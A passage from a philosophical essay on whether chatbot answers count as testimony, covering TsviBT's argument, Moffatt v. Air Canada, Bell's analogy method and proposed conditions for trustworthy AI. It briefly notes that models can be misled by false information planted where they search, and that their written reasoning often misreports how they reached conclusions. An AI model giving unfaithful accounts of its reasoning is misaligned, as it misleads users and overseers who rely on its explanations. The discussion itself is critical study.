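This last argument is the weakest, since probes have found states that differ between true and false statements on many subjects. Even if these states track only what informed people believe, a source that reported informed opinion accurately would be worth consulting. Magnus argues more convincingly that other parts of a conversation can lead a chatbot astray, so it may not use the right information even when it has it.

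His main test case was ChatGPT 3.5 in 2023, but many chatbots can now search the web and cite what they find. This answers his question about why anyone should bother with chatbots, because finding a good source often takes much longer than reading it. A lawyer who gets a link to a court's website can open it to check whether the case exists.

But a lawyer who doesn't open the link is taking the chatbot's word for what the page contains as well as for the law. Citations therefore help people like Karim far more than people like Leila. They may even make Leila worse off, since footnotes are part of the style of expert writing and so fall under Magnus's warning about style.

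Testing a chatbot on familiar questions is an imperfect guide to its reliability. Five accurate citations are some evidence that it reports pages correctly, but much weaker evidence that it will find a good page on another subject. Its developers may also have changed it since the test.

A chatbot that does the searching makes it easier to compare sources, but the comparison can go wrong in new ways. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) report that some systems already check their findings against several sources and revise their plans when the sources conflict. However, how models weigh conflicting pages is still largely opaque, and someone can mislead them by planting false information where they will find it. Marchal and colleagues also worry that AI systems will fill the web with material that seems to come from many independent sources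 but doesn't. If ten websites agree because they all copied the same generated article, they provide little more evidence than one would.

### Who stands behind the words

Someone who receives a wrong answer might want to ask whoever gave it for an explanation. TsviBT (2025), in *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, argues that with text from a language model there is nobody to ask. When a person asserts something, others can question her about what she meant and how she knows. They can also keep track of how often she is right about different subjects, such as mathematics or emotional matters, and adjust their trust in her on each. TsviBT thinks a language model has no thinker behind its words who stakes a reputation on them or can answer for them.

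Questioning people also lets us trace a claim to its origin. If Carol calls Alice a liar and Bob calls her a cheat, it matters whether both of them are relying on Eve. Users of a network trained on millions of texts usually have no way to find out whether its claims rest on a common source like Eve.

TsviBT mainly criticises people who publish a model's text as their own, and the argument against doing so is strong. A reader who thinks a colleague wrote an essay will give it the weight of the colleague's judgment, even though that judgment may have played little part in it. One commenter on TsviBT's essay notes that much the same is true of ghostwriting. Replying to another comment, TsviBT says that a model's text wouldn't be the publisher's testimony even if the model had a mind.

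The argument is less convincing for someone who knowingly asks a chatbot a question, because she can then ask why it gave N'Djamena as the capital and whether it has confused Chad with Niger. But such questions help only if the replies depend on how the chatbot arrived at its answer or on some further check, and the reply about legal databases did not depend on either.

One can also object that much human writing is anonymous. A reader who finds an unsigned article about Chad can't question the author or damage his reputation. As Magnus points out, people had similar worries about Wikipedia in its early years. If we can learn from an unsigned article, the fact that nobody has staked a reputation on a chatbot's answer doesn't show that we can't learn from it.

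This reply succeeds if "testifier" means a source reliable enough to believe. But it doesn't show that chatbots and anonymous authors are alike in other ways. Someone chose to write the unsigned article and would deserve blame for a lie in it, even if never identified. Reputation also matters. Readers sensibly trust an unsigned leaflet less than a signed one, and Wikipedia became more trustworthy partly by adopting policies that made it harder to introduce misinformation.

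A chatbot is better placed than the anonymous author in one respect, because it has something like a public record. Many people use the same chatbot under the same name, and Iizuka notes that they can test it with slightly different questions and tell each other about its quirks. But developers can make the record out of date by changing the model, and the chatbot has no apparent reason of its own to care about the record.

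How much this matters depends on the text. Another of the essay's commenters contrasts a very long number that disproves a famous mathematical conjecture with a collection of interviews with Vietnam veterans. The number is just as valuable if a model produced it, because anyone can check it, but the interviews are worthless if no veteran said these things. A chatbot's answer naming Chad's capital is closer to the number, while its advice beginning "in my experience" is closer to the interviews.

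### An airline's chatbot

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal had to decide who was responsible for a chatbot's false statement. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt looked for flights on the airline's website. Its chatbot told Moffatt that customers could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the date on the ticket, even if they had already travelled. The answer linked to another page of the website, which explained that the airline didn't give the discount after travel. Moffatt bought tickets at full price and applied for the discount later, but Air Canada refused.

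Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was just part of the website, and that the airline was responsible for all the information there. It also found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt's reliance on the chatbot's answer was reasonable, the tribunal thought, because customers had no reason to think that one part of the website was more accurate than another. It ordered Air Canada to pay $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

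So a company can be accountable for what its chatbot tells a customer, even if nobody at the company knew about the conversation. This removes part of TsviBT's worry, since Moffatt had someone to complain to and got some money back.

The tribunal's decision doesn't settle whether the chatbot asserted anything. It fits the proxy view, on which the airline made the assertion through its chatbot. It also fits the view that nobody asserted anything and the airline published misleading text, as it might have printed a wrong timetable. And it is compatible with the chatbot being a speaker, because employers can be liable for what their employees tell customers, and those employees are speakers. The tribunal didn't need to choose between these views and had no evidence about how the chatbot worked, so its decision doesn't support any particular view about language models.

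The case also has little bearing on Leila's situation. Moffatt was a customer asking an airline about its own fares, so the airline had a duty to take care. A company that offers a general-purpose chatbot has no comparable connection with the capital of Chad. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts.

### Treating a chatbot as if it were a testifier

Bell thinks philosophers have spent too much effort on inventing new concepts such as AI-testimony. He recommends modelling an AI system as a human testifier, without claiming that it is one, when the two play similar roles. The method relies on Mary Hesse's account of analogies in science, which Bell adapts slightly. We may draw a conclusion about the AI system from the human case if

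1. the two have similar observable features;
2. in the human case, those features cause or ground the property that interests us; and
3. we know of no difference that would stop them from doing the same in the AI system.

Suppose a user wants to know which of two chatbots to believe about a medical question. People face the same problem with human experts, and philosophers have suggested looking at each expert's past accuracy, interests and biases, and whether other experts agree. Bell thinks users can judge chatbots in the same way, because no important difference between chatbots and people affects how well these features indicate who is right.

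This seems correct for past accuracy but doubtful for agreement. Agreement between two doctors with different training is good evidence, but two chatbots may agree because they learned the same mistake from the same texts. Bell could answer by changing the comparison, as he recommends when the first one is too crude, to two doctors who learned everything from the same textbook. We would give their agreement less weight. The method works well here, but only because we already knew something about how developers train chatbots.

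Bell accepts that the method is less suited to questions about a system's internal workings, such as how its training affects the reliability of its answers. He lists differences between chatbots and people, including sincerity, beliefs, vulnerability to the consequences of being wrong, and the capacity to be a proper target of resentment. Accountability depends on these traits, though they matter little when we choose between two chatbots. So by Bell's conditions, the fact that we blame human testifiers doesn't show that it makes sense to blame a chatbot.

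Marchal and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research propose three conditions that AI systems would have to meet to deserve trust. They focus mainly on future systems that pursue knowledge without constant human input, but the conditions can also apply to a chatbot.

The system must have *demonstrable competence*, which includes keeping up with change. For example, a system that learns there is a new pope should also update what it says about the Church's likely positions. It must also be able to tell established facts from inference, opinion and speculation, which Marchal and colleagues say current models often confuse.

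The system's claims must be *falsifiable*. On request, it should show what evidence it used, how it weighed conflicting sources and what would make its conclusion false. This account must match how the system reached its conclusion, and Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that models' written reasoning often doesn't. They also cite evidence that people can become more confident in a system just because it offers an explanation, so an inaccurate account could be worse than none.

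Finally, the system should show *epistemically virtuous behaviour*, such as avoiding false statements, admitting the limits of its knowledge and revising its views. Marchal and colleagues think reliable behaviour of this kind serves the same purpose as human virtue, regardless of the system's internal states.

If a chatbot reliably says "I don't know" when it doesn't know, then whether it is humble or only behaves as if it were plausibly makes little difference to a user who only wants accurate information. The difference matters more to someone who wants to hold the chatbot itself responsible. Showing its evidence makes a chatbot easier to correct, but doesn't make it responsible for what it says.

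Marchal and colleagues also propose building institutions around these systems, with secure credentials that identify a system and its owner, records of where information came from, standards for use in fields such as medicine and law, and procedures for correcting errors and compensating for them. Much of this would hold people and companies accountable instead of the chatbot, as in Moffatt's case.

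Such institutions could also affect whether Leila is entitled to take a chatbot at its word. Most people believe a pharmacist who tells them how many tablets to take, without asking about her record. They can do this partly because she had to pass examinations and someone would investigate if she gave dangerous advice. A reductionist would say that patients know enough about this system to have good evidence for what the pharmacist tells them. An anti-reductionist would say that patients don't need this evidence, but that the system makes their trust less likely to be misplaced.

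If comparable institutions backed a chatbot, the reductionist could explain Leila's case in the same way. The anti-reductionist would have more trouble, because a licence doesn't give a machine the natural truthfulness that Reid saw in people. But Leila may not need a default right to believe what she is told. If she has found the chatbot right on many easy factual questions, she already has some reason to believe it about the capital of Chad. She has much less reason to believe it about the right dose of a medicine, because her experience with capitals is little help there and a mistake could hurt her.
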